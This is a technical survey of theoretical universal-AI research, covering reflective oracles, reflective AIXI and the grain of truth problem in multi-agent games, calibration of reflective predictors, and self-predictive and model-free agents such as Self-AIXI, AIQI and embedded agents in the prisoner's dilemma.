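AIXI considers every environment that a program can compute or approximate from below. To simulate an environment that contains a second AIXI, a program would have to produce that AIXI's actions, and Leike and Hutter proved that no program can compute them exactly. Approximation from below doesn't help, because a program that could approximate a deterministic policy this way could also compute it exactly, by waiting until the probability of some action rose above zero. AIXI's policy is therefore harder to compute than any environment it considers, so when two AIXIs play against each other, each faces an environment that it doesn't consider.

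Giving the agent more computing power does not solve this problem. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) note in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that an oracle that decides whether programs halt answers questions only about programs that don't use it. An agent with such an oracle could predict more worlds, but not a world containing a second agent with the same oracle. Real agents, by contrast, cannot be more powerful than the environment they are part of, according to MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015).

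The game of matching pennies shows that the difficulty doesn't come from AIXI's definition. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and that each knows the other's source code. If the first player chose heads and the second could predict this, the second would choose tails. But the first could predict that too, and would also choose tails. No pair of fixed choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly. If each tries to predict by running the other's code, neither program finishes.

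Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players randomize. They also list a game's players separately from the rest of the world, as though players were a different kind of thing. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano wanted to treat an opponent as an ordinary part of the environment, like a rock or a cloud.

### Questions about programs that ask the same questions

Their solution is an oracle for programs that can flip coins and consult that same oracle. A query consists of a program T, an input x and a number p between 0 and 1. It asks whether T, given x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if its answers satisfy two conditions:

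- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is 1.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is 0.

If T always outputs 0 or 1, these conditions determine the oracle's answer unless T outputs 1 with probability exactly p. In that case, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability.

This freedom removes the usual contradiction. Consider a program D that asks whether D outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 and then outputs the opposite answer. (Programs can refer to their own code by a standard technique.) Any fixed answer would be wrong, because D would always output 0 if the answer were 1 and always output 1 if it were 0. Now suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability q, so that D outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, but then q would be 1 and 1 − q would be 0. If 1 − q were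 below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, but then q would be 0 and 1 − q would be 1. So q must be 1/2. D then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may answer at random. If D asks about 0.7 instead, the same reasoning gives q = 0.3.

Some programs may never produce an answer. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.1, and otherwise runs forever. The conditions then let the oracle treat the probability of 1 as any number from 0.6 to 0.9. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, the oracle must use one such number q for each program and input, answering 1 for every p below q and 0 for every p above it. A program can find q to any accuracy by asking about 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. The oracle thus divides all the missing probability between the two outputs, so every program yields a proper probability measure, but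 nothing ensures that the division is sensible.

### Matching pennies with an oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues build a player from a single query. The player has a program E that outputs 1 with probability

½ · (value of heads − value of tails + 1)

and asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. This is so when heads is worth more than tails. The player chooses heads if the answer is 1 and tails if it is 0. To estimate the values, E runs a model of the world, and that model may contain the other player, who consults the same oracle.

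Let g be the probability that the first player chooses heads and h the probability that the second does. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. For the first player, heads has expected value h and tails has expected value 1 − h, so its program outputs 1 with probability h. For the second, heads has expected value 1 − g and tails has expected value g, so its program outputs 1 with probability 1 − g.

Suppose h is greater than 1/2. The first player then always chooses heads, so g = 1. The second player's program never outputs 1, so the second player always chooses tails and h = 0, which is a contradiction. If h is less than 1/2, then g = 0 and h = 1, which is also a contradiction. So h is 1/2. If g were anything but 1/2, the second player would make a fixed choice and h would be 0 or 1, so g must also be 1/2. These probabilities are the game's only Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle's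 answers at an exact tie, not from an instruction in either player.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in every such game, the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to their queries satisfy the two conditions. The result depends on each player comparing actions by changing its own action in the model while holding everyone else's behavior fixed, as causal decision theory recommends. Two copies of such a player would therefore both defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, whereas agents that treat their own actions as evidence about their copies may cooperate.

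### Why such oracles exist and how to approximate one

For the program D, a graph shows why a consistent answer exists. For each guess q, plot the answers that would be correct if the guess were right. The graph stays at 1 while q is below 1/2, drops vertically at 1/2, where every answer is correct, and stays at 0 after that. It must cross the diagonal, where the guess equals the correct answer. Without random answers, the vertical part would be missing and the graph could jump over the diagonal.

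Fallenstein and colleagues apply the same idea to all queries at once. They use a generalization of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a fixed point if, among other conditions, the correct answers to every guess form a set without gaps. The oracle meets this condition because it can answer randomly. For a suitable finite set of queries, a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game gives the oracle's answers. If there are n queries and each query's program consults the oracle at most B times, the game needs n(2B + 1) players. Ten queries with at most three consultations each therefore need 70 players.

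Kakutani's theorem gives no method for finding the oracle. Leike and colleagues found one that works in the limit:

1. Put all queries in a fixed order.
2. At stage k, consider tables that give each of the first k queries a probability of the answer 1, rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). At stage 3, each of three queries has nine possible entries, so there are 729 tables.
3. Run the programs in these queries for k steps, with the table in place of the oracle. Treat a program as silent if it takes longer or asks about a later query. Reject the table if it violates either condition.
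4. Extend a table that passes to a finer one for stage k + 1. If no extension passes, go back and try another table.

Cutting programs short can only lower the probabilities of their outputs, so the shortened programs never trigger a condition that the full programs would not. A rounded copy of a true reflective oracle therefore always passes. Such oracles exist, so the search never runs out of tables. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search returns to it only finitely often. The tables converge to a reflective oracle, although there is no general way to tell when the search has backed out of a stage for the last time.

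Reflective oracles therefore can't decide in general whether programs halt. If they could, a program could work out the limit-computable oracle's answer about that program and then do the opposite with certainty, which the two conditions rule out. The oracle's random answers prevent programs from getting enough information to do this.

### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used the oracle to rebuild Solomonoff's predictor and then AIXI. Their predictor draws a program at random, with shorter ones more likely, and uses the oracle to fill in its missing probability. It then calculates the probability that this program would have produced the history so far. With that probability, it keeps the program and outputs the program's next bit; otherwise, it draws again. If two equally likely programs give the history probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, the predictor keeps the first four times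 as often, as Bayes's rule requires. A program with access to the oracle can do all of this, so the predictor is one of its own hypotheses.

This gives a new answer to Putnam's argument about sequences that defeat any given predictor. Consider an environment that always outputs the bit the reflective predictor considers less likely. The environment can identify that bit only by querying the oracle, and, as with program D, each bit ends up with probability 1/2. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor prove that the predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities in every environment that a program with the oracle can compute, including this one.

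Reflective AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a mixture of the same kind. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it is in such a world, it roughly plays a Nash equilibrium. It can also handle ties between actions, which can keep a program's guesses about the best action from ever settling. Like the players of matching pennies, it asks the oracle to compare two actions. If the actions are worth 0.7 and 0.4, the probability in the query is 0.65, which is above 1/2, so the oracle has to pick the better action. If they are worth the same, either answer is acceptable.

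Because one reflective oracle is limit-computable, a randomized program can get closer to reflective AIXI's ideal behavior the longer it runs. Wyeth and Hutter point out that no one has shown as much for exact AIXI. They also consider reflective AIXI an underappreciated approach to embedded agency. Its hypotheses cover the process that produces its own actions, so, unlike in the analysis of joint AIXI, there is no need to treat those actions as an adversary's choices.

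### Known games and unknown games

Leike and colleagues turned this construction into a general solution of the grain of truth problem. Their class consists of all environments that a program with the oracle can compute, once the oracle has filled in the missing probability. It includes every computable environment. For any lower semicomputable prior over the class, the mixture is also in the class, and a program with the oracle can compute a Bayes-optimal policy for it. Each agent's hypotheses therefore include worlds that contain several of these agents. Leike gives the full proofs in his thesis.

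In the easiest case, all agents know the game and each other's policies. Each policy is then defined in terms of the others, and the oracle makes this circular definition consistent. The resulting policies form a Nash equilibrium and remain best responses even after histories that never occur.

Agents that don't know what game they are in can do much worse, even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues put two Bayesian agents in a repeated game of matching pennies without telling them the rules or even that another player exists. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second one third. Against the other's routine, the first could win every round by always playing heads, and the second could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads. But with suitable dogmatic priors, each agent expects a reward of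 0 forever if it departs from its own routine, so neither does. Both correctly predict the results of their own routines, but they never reach an equilibrium.

Thompson sampling overcomes this because it keeps acting on hypotheses that a Bayes-optimal agent would never test. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents use it, then for every ε > 0, the probability that a given agent's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. This holds in every multi-agent environment that a program with the oracle can compute. The agents need not know the game or how many opponents they have, if any. With the limit-computable oracle, their policies are also limit-computable.

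This guarantee, like asymptotic optimality, still holds for agents that have ruined their prospects along the way. They also don't learn how to respond in situations that never arise.

Kalai and Lehrer's own case lies in between. The players know the game but not the others' strategies, and they are Bayesian, with no exploration added. The 2016 paper treated convergence here as an immediate consequence of the older theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper neither stated nor proved this result fully correctly. In a paper posted in August 2025, they prove that in any computable repeated game in which players see each other's actions, Bayesian players with suitable beliefs eventually play almost exactly as in an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, although the 2016 paper had claimed that they do.

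To supply the beliefs, Wyeth and colleagues had to construct a single strategy that dominates every strategy in the class and also belongs to the class. This is difficult because simplicity weights add up to less than 1, and dividing by their total requires a number that the program can't approximate from below. Their construction instead uses a program that looks up its own completed probabilities through the oracle, without having to simulate itself, and divides by those. They found no such fix for Thompson sampling, where the prior's weights have to add up to 1 because otherwise the agent might try to draw a hypothesis and never get one.

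In their theorem, randomized play emerges among players who have no reason to randomize. A Bayesian always has a deterministic best response, but that response may not be in the class. When players who care almost only about the next round play matching pennies, their play approaches an even chance of heads and tails.

### Two impossibility theorems

Earlier results had suggested that no such class existed. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that for many repeated games, no class of strategies satisfies all of four conditions. Players must learn to predict each other, the class must be closed under simple changes such as renaming actions, each player must always have a nearly best response in the class, and every randomized strategy must have a deterministic counterpart in the class that only takes actions the randomized one takes with at least some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues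 show that their class violates the last condition. Their counterexample is a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle for the action of the t-th program in a list of all programs and takes the other action. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere in the list, and at the corresponding step it takes an action that the counterexample never takes, so it cannot be the required counterpart.

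Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that if one adds a small random number to each payoff, players almost never face an exact tie and so have no reason to randomize. In a game like matching pennies, they then can't be rational and also predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow payoffs to be arbitrary real numbers. The oracle's choices about missing probability also affect the values of actions and can make two of those values exactly equal. This answers the objection mathematically, but the solution is delicate because the theorem needs computable payoffs and exact ties, and noisy real-world payoffs would meet neither condition.

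### Hypotheses built from the predictor's own forecasts

In August 2026 Kusum returned to prediction, in a project supervised by Wyeth and Ebtekar. A program with the oracle can compute the reflective predictor's forecasts to any accuracy, so it can also compute any new forecasts that a program derives from them. The new forecasts form another hypothesis in the class that the reflective predictor dominates. Solomonoff's M lacks this property because its forecasts are only limit-computable, and hypotheses built from them can fall outside the class that M dominates.

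This helps, for example, with the rule that each even bit copies the odd bit before it, which M can fail to learn. Kusum compares the reflective predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and uses the predictor's own forecasts on odd bits. Both have the same loss on the odd bits, so the predictor can't make up for extra loss on the even bits by doing better on the odd ones, as M can. On every sequence, the predictor's total log loss on the even bits exceeds that of the rule by at most the length of the rule's description plus a constant.

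For a 100-bit rule, ignoring the constant, the predictor can give the correct bit a probability below 0.9 at most about 660 times, because each such forecast adds at least 0.152 bits to a total loss that cannot exceed 100 bits. The same inequality limits the sum of the plain errors to about 69. Bauwens and Kuznetsov had proved that the normalized version of M has no such bound.

Kusum's main theorem covers rules that only restrict the probabilities. Such an incomplete model gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u for the probability that the next bit is 1, and both may depend on the history. Where the model is silent, the bounds are 0 and 1. Let dₜ be the distance from the predictor's forecast at step t to the permitted interval. If the true source respects the bounds, then

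E[ Σₜ dₜ² ] ≤ ½ · ln 2 · ( K(l, u) + C )

where K(l, u) is the length of the shortest program for the bounds and C is a constant that doesn't depend on them. This is Solomonoff's bound with the model's complexity in place of the source's. The source itself may be incomputable.

In the proof, the comparison hypothesis moves each forecast to the nearest permitted value. Suppose the model permits only probabilities of at least 0.6 and the predictor's forecast is 0.5. Moving the forecast to 0.6 lowers the expected log loss for every true probability in the permitted interval. If the true probability is 0.8, the gain is about 0.10 in natural-logarithm units. If it is exactly 0.6, the gain is still just above 0.02, which is twice the squared distance between 0.5 and 0.6. Dominance limits the total gain, so the predictor can't stay outside the interval for long. An extended version covers statements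 about the next m bits, such as "at least one of the next ten is a 1", with a bound that grows slightly faster than m.

The idea of incomplete models comes from Kosoy, who in 2017 constructed a forecaster that learns a much wider variety of them than Kusum considers. Kusum's models are limited to intervals, but Kusum's theorem applies to the natural reflective counterpart of Solomonoff's predictor and gives an explicit error bound.

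A stochastic rule for selected bits is the special case in which the two bounds are equal wherever the rule applies. For example, if each even bit copies the bit before it with probability 0.9, then with probability 1 the reflective predictor's estimate of the chance of a copy converges to 0.9, whatever process produces the odd bits. If the odd bits are read as actions and the even bits as percepts, a reflective version of joint AIXI would learn to predict its next percept in every computable environment, random or not, however it chose its actions.

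### Calibration on every sequence

A forecaster is calibrated if, over many forecasts, events to which it gives a probability of about 0.7 happen about 70 percent of the time. A Bayesian forecaster expects to be calibrated, but this is usually guaranteed only if its prior is right. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every infinite sequence, including sequences that no program could produce.

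The proof uses the fact that one could profit by betting against a miscalibrated predictor. Suppose the predictor keeps forecasting a 0.7 probability of a one, but only 60 percent of these bits are ones. A comparison hypothesis that lowers each of these forecasts to 0.616 gains about 0.032 bits per forecast on average. If its description takes 100 bits, dominance limits its total gain to 100 bits, again leaving out a constant, so the discrepancy can't last beyond about 3,100 such forecasts. The theorem requires the predictor to make forecasts in the relevant range often enough. It gives less weight to forecasts near the edge of the range so that a program can compute the weights.

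The predictor stays calibrated even against an adversary that computes its forecasts from outside and always outputs the less likely bit. If the predictor gave 1 a probability below 0.4 infinitely often, the adversary would output 1 each time, which would contradict calibration. The forecasts must therefore settle near 1/2. Calibration is still a weak requirement, since a forecaster that always gave 1/2 would be calibrated on the sequence 010101… despite its obvious pattern.

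Kusum also asks whether the predictor's forecasts are enough to reconstruct every hypothesis in its class. Dominance doesn't guarantee this, since two measures can agree within a factor of 2 on every string while only one encodes an incomputable sequence in its probabilities. Kusum modifies the predictor so that one can recover every hypothesis from it. The modified predictor stores the hypotheses' forecasts at the histories 0, 10, 110 and so on, encoding a forecast p as the probability 1/3 + p/3. Any sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so the change lowers a sequence's probability by at most a factor of 3. It remains open whether the original predictor already has this property, and whether any dominant predictor in the class lacks it.

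### Which oracle, and how much computation

The theorems about several agents assume that all of them use the same reflective oracle, though many such oracles exist. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some oracle. Suppose two drivers only want to choose the same side of the road. One oracle makes both drive on the left, another makes both drive on the right, and a third makes each pick a side at random, so that they collide half the time. By assuming a shared oracle, the theory assumes that the drivers already share a convention, and it doesn't explain where that convention came from.

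Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. They also doubt that a real Bayesian would start from an equilibrium. For example, someone who has seen an opponent in rock-paper-scissors choose rock most of the time will probably choose paper instead of randomizing. The assumption matters less for one agent in an ordinary world, since the guarantees don't require the true environment to use the oracle.

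Reflective oracles also differ in power. When a program never halts, the oracle can complete it in any way, so every probability measure is computable with some reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues don't know whether any measures beyond the ordinary computable ones are computable with every reflective oracle, or whether reflective oracles are the only natural solution to the grain of truth problem.

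Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge that the real world contains no reflective oracles. They expect that real systems will have to predict each other while uncertain about the results of calculations they haven't finished. The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable variant that answers questions only about programs that run for a short enough time. It suggests that this variant could probably support a reflective version of AIXItl, Hutter's computable agent, but doesn't construct one.

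Wyeth and Hutter regard unbounded computation as reflective AIXI's one serious limitation. An agent that can already finish every calculation its hypotheses require gains nothing from faster hardware or more efficient code. Reflective AIXI can model other agents that are as capable as itself, but it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve itself or reason about a successor that thinks faster.

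## Agents that predict their own actions, since 2023

AIXI replans its whole future at every step and then discards the calculation. Game-playing programs such as DeepMind's MuZero reuse what earlier searches found. MuZero searches some moves ahead and trains a neural network to predict which moves the search will select. Later searches start from these predictions.

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an ideal agent, Self-AIXI, that predicts its own future behavior. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as it expects to. It takes the action with the highest estimate. Two later constructions change what the agent predicts. AIQI predicts its rewards directly, without a model of the environment, and embedded universal predictive intelligence predicts the agent and its world together.

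### Improving on a prediction

Self-AIXI uses two mixtures. One is the mixture ξ over environments, as in AIXI. The other, ζ, is a mixture over policies that the agent might be following. Each policy π starts with a weight ω(π), and Bayes's rule updates the weights after every action a:

new ω(π) = old ω(π) · π(a | history) / ζ(a | history)

Policies that predicted the agent's actions well therefore gain weight. Let Q(π, ν, a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a now and then following π in environment ν. Self-AIXI takes the action

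arg max(a) Σ ω(π) · w(ν) · Q(π, ν, a), summed over all policies π and environments ν

where ω and w are the current weights. The only maximum is over the present action.

The agent chooses an action that it estimates to be at least as good as letting ζ choose. It then adds this action to its history, and ζ learns to predict such choices. Once ζ predicts these one-step improvements, choosing the best action given those predictions amounts to planning two steps ahead, and repeating the process extends the planning further.

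Self-AIXI, unlike AIXI, can in principle predict that it will choose badly after being damaged, because its mixture over policies, ζ, can include a policy that acts at random once an anvil has hit the robot's computer. It still separates itself from the world, however, because its actions never change the weights it gives to environments, and its percepts never directly change the weights it gives to policies.

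### What the proof had to assume

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected value under ξ approaches AIXI's, whichever environment in the class is the true one. They made two assumptions about the agent's policy in the proof.

The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies in ζ. Adding it to the class changes ζ, which changes the policy, so this is the grain-of-truth problem applied to the agent itself. Catt and colleagues left this problem open. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues and, independently, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* showed that reflective oracles provide a suitable class.

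The second assumption concerns actions that the agent doesn't take. The shortfall after an action is the best achievable value minus the value of behaving as ζ predicts. Catt and colleagues call a policy "sensible off-policy" if, on average, the largest shortfall after any action is at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the agent's own action. They require 1 + α to be less than 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the largest shortfall must therefore be, on average, less than about 11 percent bigger than the shortfall after the agent's own action.

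A game shows why the proof needs this. In each round, the agent chooses between a safe door, which leads to a reward of 0.3 at the next step, and a door to a room with two buttons. One button gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The agent knows all this. Suppose ζ contains only two policies. The lazy policy, with weight 0.95, always takes the safe door but would press the button that gives 0 if it were in the room. The other, with weight 0.05, is Self-AIXI's own policy.

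With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the room gives a 5 percent chance of earning 1 in this and every later round, and a 95 percent chance of losing this round's 0.3. On average, this is worth a steady 0.28 per round, so Self-AIXI takes the safe door. The lazy policy does too, so the weights never change and Self-AIXI never enters the room, although it would press the right button if it entered. AIXI would enter the room in the first round.

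The agent's policy is in the class, and ζ predicts every action the agent takes, but its prediction for a situation that never arises is wrong. The shortfall after the untried door is about 27 percent larger than after the safe one, so the second assumption fails. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this assumption holds for Self-AIXI except in exotic classes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports a proof that its version of the condition fails for Solomonoff mixtures, the case that matters most for a universal agent.

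Catt and colleagues compared practical approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI in five small games. After 10,000 steps, the self-predicting agent did better in three games and about equally well in the other two. In a 4 × 4 grid, for example, it averaged a reward of 0.24 per step, while the AIXI approximation averaged 0. Both agents simulated 500 futures before every action, and the self-predicting agent used predictions of its own actions to choose moves within those simulations. The experiment shows that self-prediction can help planning, but it doesn't test an agent that replaces planning with self-prediction.

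### Predicting returns instead of environments

Much of practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning the agent learns how much reward its actions bring without learning to predict what the world will do. Until 2026, every agent with an optimality proof for general environments used a model. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presented the first exception, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI).

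AIQI predicts its return, the discounted sum of its future rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It counts only rewards from the next H steps and rounds the result down to a multiple of 1/M. If M is 10, a return of 0.57 becomes 0.5. Its hypotheses, called return-predictors, give a probability for each rounded return after any history and action. AIQI weights them by Bayes's rule, as Solomonoff's method weights hypotheses about sequences.

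The delay before a return is known complicates learning. If H is 66, an agent at step 1,000 can't yet calculate its return from step 990, because that return depends on rewards up to step 1,055. Kim and Lee therefore insert returns into the history only at every Nth step, where N is at least H. To predict the return at step 1,000 with N = 104, AIQI uses the known returns from steps 896, 792 and so on. It keeps 104 separate mixtures, one for each possible remainder when the step number is divided by 104.

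At each step, with probability 1 − τ, AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return. Otherwise, it picks an action at random. It doesn't simulate the world or plan ahead.

The optimality theorem requires a grain of truth, meaning that each mixture must contain the return-predictor that is correct for AIQI in the true environment. This requirement is circular because the correct predictor depends on AIQI's behavior, which depends on the mixtures. A reflective oracle resolves the circularity if a program with access to the oracle can compute the true environment's probabilities and the agent can break ties at random.

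Under this condition, Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can come within any chosen margin ε of optimal. With probability 1, the gap between the best achievable value and AIQI's value eventually stays at or below ε, apart from excesses that shrink to zero. The designer has to choose the settings to suit ε:

- τ ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10
- M ≥ 10/(ε(1 − γ))
- H large enough that later rewards carry at most ε(1 − γ)/10 of the total weight
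- N ≥ H + log(ε/5)/log γ

For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, AIQI can take a random action once in a thousand steps, distinguish 1,000 levels of return, look 66 steps ahead and use 104 mixtures.

### How random actions replace the assumption

The proof begins with dominance, which makes the return predictions converge along the agent's own path. AIQI gives every action a probability of at least τ divided by the number of actions. Any short sequence of actions therefore has some minimum probability, so the predictions must become accurate for that sequence too. Random exploration thus makes the "sensible off-policy" assumption unnecessary.

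Accurate predictions make AIQI nearly one-step optimal, which means that changing only its present action would gain it very little. To get from there to full optimality, Kim and Lee use the inequality

gap now ≤ one-step gap now + γ · expected gap at the next step

where the next step follows the action for which AIQI's long-term loss is greatest. Applying this L times leaves a discounted sum of one-step gaps plus at most γ^L. With the settings above, L is 39 and γ^L is about 0.016. The remaining terms keep the total within 0.1.

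The same argument works for Self-AIXI if it also takes random actions at a fixed rate. In the game with two doors, these actions sometimes take the agent into the room, where it usually presses the right button. The lazy policy loses weight each time, and the agent eventually starts to enter by choice. Kim and Lee still assume that the true environment and the agent's own policy are in their respective classes, but they no longer need the condition on untried actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead avoids that condition by letting the agent plan further ahead as time goes on.

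Self-AIXI was meant to match AIXI, which may stop exploring. Kim and Lee's repaired version has a different goal. It comes close to optimal in the true environment, but it can never stop exploring. With two actions and τ = 0.001, it has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of jumping off Cohen and colleagues' cliff each time it stands at the edge, and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 10,000 such occasions.

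The theorem also doesn't show how long learning takes. In the example with ε = 0.1 and two actions, the proof's bound applies only once the total prediction error has fallen below about 10^(−129), because some sequences of 39 steps are that improbable. AIQI may do well much sooner, but no theorem guarantees it.

Learning from someone else's experience can also mislead AIQI. Kim and Lee construct a game in which, for example, pressing A five times in a row gives a reward of 1, starting with A but then pressing anything else gives 0, and starting with another button gives 0.2. Suppose AIQI learns from the records of a player who completes the sequence in only 10 percent of the games that start with A. It will predict an average reward of 0.1 after A and 0.2 after any other button, and so avoid A. An agent that learned the rules from the same records would predict a reward of 1 for pressing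 A five times.

### Self and world in one mixture

Self-AIXI and AIQI don't use the evidence that an agent's own actions provide about other agents like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, written mostly by researchers at Google, with Hutter as a co-author, describes an agent that uses this evidence.

The agent's hypotheses are universes, probability distributions over the whole sequence of actions and percepts. A universe describes the behavior of the agent and everything around it, including other agents that are learning about it. The agent updates the weights in its mixture over universes, ρ, after actions as well as percepts. To choose an action, it predicts with ρ what will follow if it takes that action, conditioning on the action as evidence. Joint AIXI does the same, and this makes the agent an evidential decision-maker. These predictions are defined only if ρ gives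 every possible history a positive probability, a condition that the paper calls a grain of uncertainty.

The paper measures how strongly the prior links the agent to its surroundings. For a universe made up of policy π and environment ν, it defines the degree of functional similarity as

log( w(π and ν together) / (w(π) · w(ν)) )

If the prior treats the two as independent, this is zero, and the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. The paper proves that they are never independent under a Solomonoff prior. Describing two unrelated agents of 100 bits each takes about 200 bits, but describing two identical ones takes little more than 100, so a simplicity prior favors a universe where the agents are identical. The shorter description also lowers the bound on the agent's total prediction error, although the actual error needn't fall by as much.

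### A prisoner's dilemma between possible copies

The paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a classical player treats the opponent's probability of cooperating, p, as fixed. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, so defecting is always better by 1.

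Suppose an embedded agent gives probability α to the hypothesis that its opponent is an exact copy that will make the same choice. If the opponent is not a copy, it chooses independently and cooperates half the time. With α = 0.7, if the agent cooperates, the opponent cooperates with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so cooperating is worth 0.85 × 2 = 1.7. If the agent defects, the opponent cooperates with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so defecting is worth 0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.3, and the agent therefore cooperates.

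| Probability of a copy | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Cooperation is the better choice whenever α is above one half, however often an independent opponent cooperates.

In repeated play, agents can become convinced that they are copies. The paper considers two identical agents that care only about the current round and don't know that they are identical. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly chosen policy defects in each of the first k rounds against an opponent that also defects. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability of the copy hypothesis has risen from α to

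α / (α + (1 − α) · m)

For example, let α be 0.3 and let m be 0.5 after one round and 0.35 after two. The probability rises to 0.46 and then 0.55, so both agents defect twice and cooperate from the third round on. But m cannot fall below the prior weight of policies that defect forever. If that weight is 0.2, agents that start with α at or below 1/6 never cooperate.

### Equilibria in which a deviation is informative

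The definition of a Nash equilibrium assumes that if one player deviates, the others keep their strategies. The embedded agents don't assume this, so the paper defines two new equilibria.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is an example. If each player believes that both will cooperate, except for a vanishingly small probability that both will defect, then each expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Both therefore cooperate, which is consistent with their beliefs.

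An embedded equilibrium also requires the players to agree on what a deviation would imply. They share a probability distribution over universes consistent with a known relation between the players, such as running the same program. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium for copies, although it is never a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. An embedded equilibrium differs from a correlated equilibrium, in which players act on signals from a common source but assume that their own deviation would leave the others' actions unchanged.

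The paper proves that in repeated games where players know their own payoffs and see all actions, embedded agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all use the same mixture, they approach an embedded equilibrium. These theorems assume that each agent's mixture contains the true universe, including the agent itself.

The paper shows that in general environments, where agents also have to learn their rewards and may not see everything, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, dogmatic priors can keep every agent following its given policy. Knowing that agents reach such an equilibrium therefore barely narrows down what they will do.

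### When an action is evidence about someone else

The case for cooperation is clearest when two deterministic programs are identical and receive identical inputs. They can't choose differently, so they get 2 points each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. A causal decision theorist replies that one program's choice doesn't affect the other's, and that defecting would bring one more point whatever the other does. The two sides disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining a different choice.

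With imperfect copies, it matters why the actions are correlated. If both agents decide by the same kind of reasoning, the outcome of one agent's reasoning is good evidence about the other's. If their actions were similar because of something else, such as a shared habit, an agent that breaks the habit after careful thought learns little about an opponent that hasn't thought about it. The mixture ρ conditions on the action, not on the reasoning that produced it. The paper acknowledges that its measure of functional similarity picks up any dependence in the prior, whether or not it comes from similar programs. Conditioning on the action makes copies cooperate, but it can also make an agent avoid a good action because taking it would be a sign of damaged circuits, as may happen with joint AIXI.

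Random exploration can destroy the evidence that one agent's action predicts the other's. Suppose two copies cooperate, but each takes a random action once in a thousand steps, independently of the other. Each then defects by chance about once in 2,000 rounds, and nearly every time it finds that the other cooperated and it received 3. The paper's convergence theorem implies that an embedded agent that explored this way would learn that its defection doesn't predict the other's, and it would then defect on purpose. This agrees with Kim and Lee's proof that AIQI agents converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, which means defection for players who care almost only about the current round. Cooperation between embedded agents lasts because they never test what would happen if they defected. The paper leaves it to future work to adapt active exploration to such agents.

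An opponent running a different program could also exploit the agent's reasoning by imitating the agent for a hundred rounds and then defecting when the stakes are highest. That single mismatch would refute the agent's hypothesis that the opponent is an exact copy, but only after the agent had suffered the loss.

The paper shows that an ordinary Bayesian agent, even without being embedded, cooperates under the same condition on α if its hypotheses include an environment that copies its actions. This agent wrongly believes that its cooperation causes the other agent to cooperate. The argument for embeddedness is that simplicity justifies taking copies seriously, whereas adding a copying environment to the hypotheses looks arbitrary.

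That reason depends on the reference machine. Suppose the only alternatives are a copy, which takes 5 extra bits to specify, and an opponent that always defects, which takes 10. The probability of a copy is then about 97 percent, and the agent cooperates. On a machine where the copy takes 12 bits and the defector still takes 10, the probability of a copy is 20 percent, and the agent defects. Evidence can correct a low initial probability in repeated play, but not in a single round.

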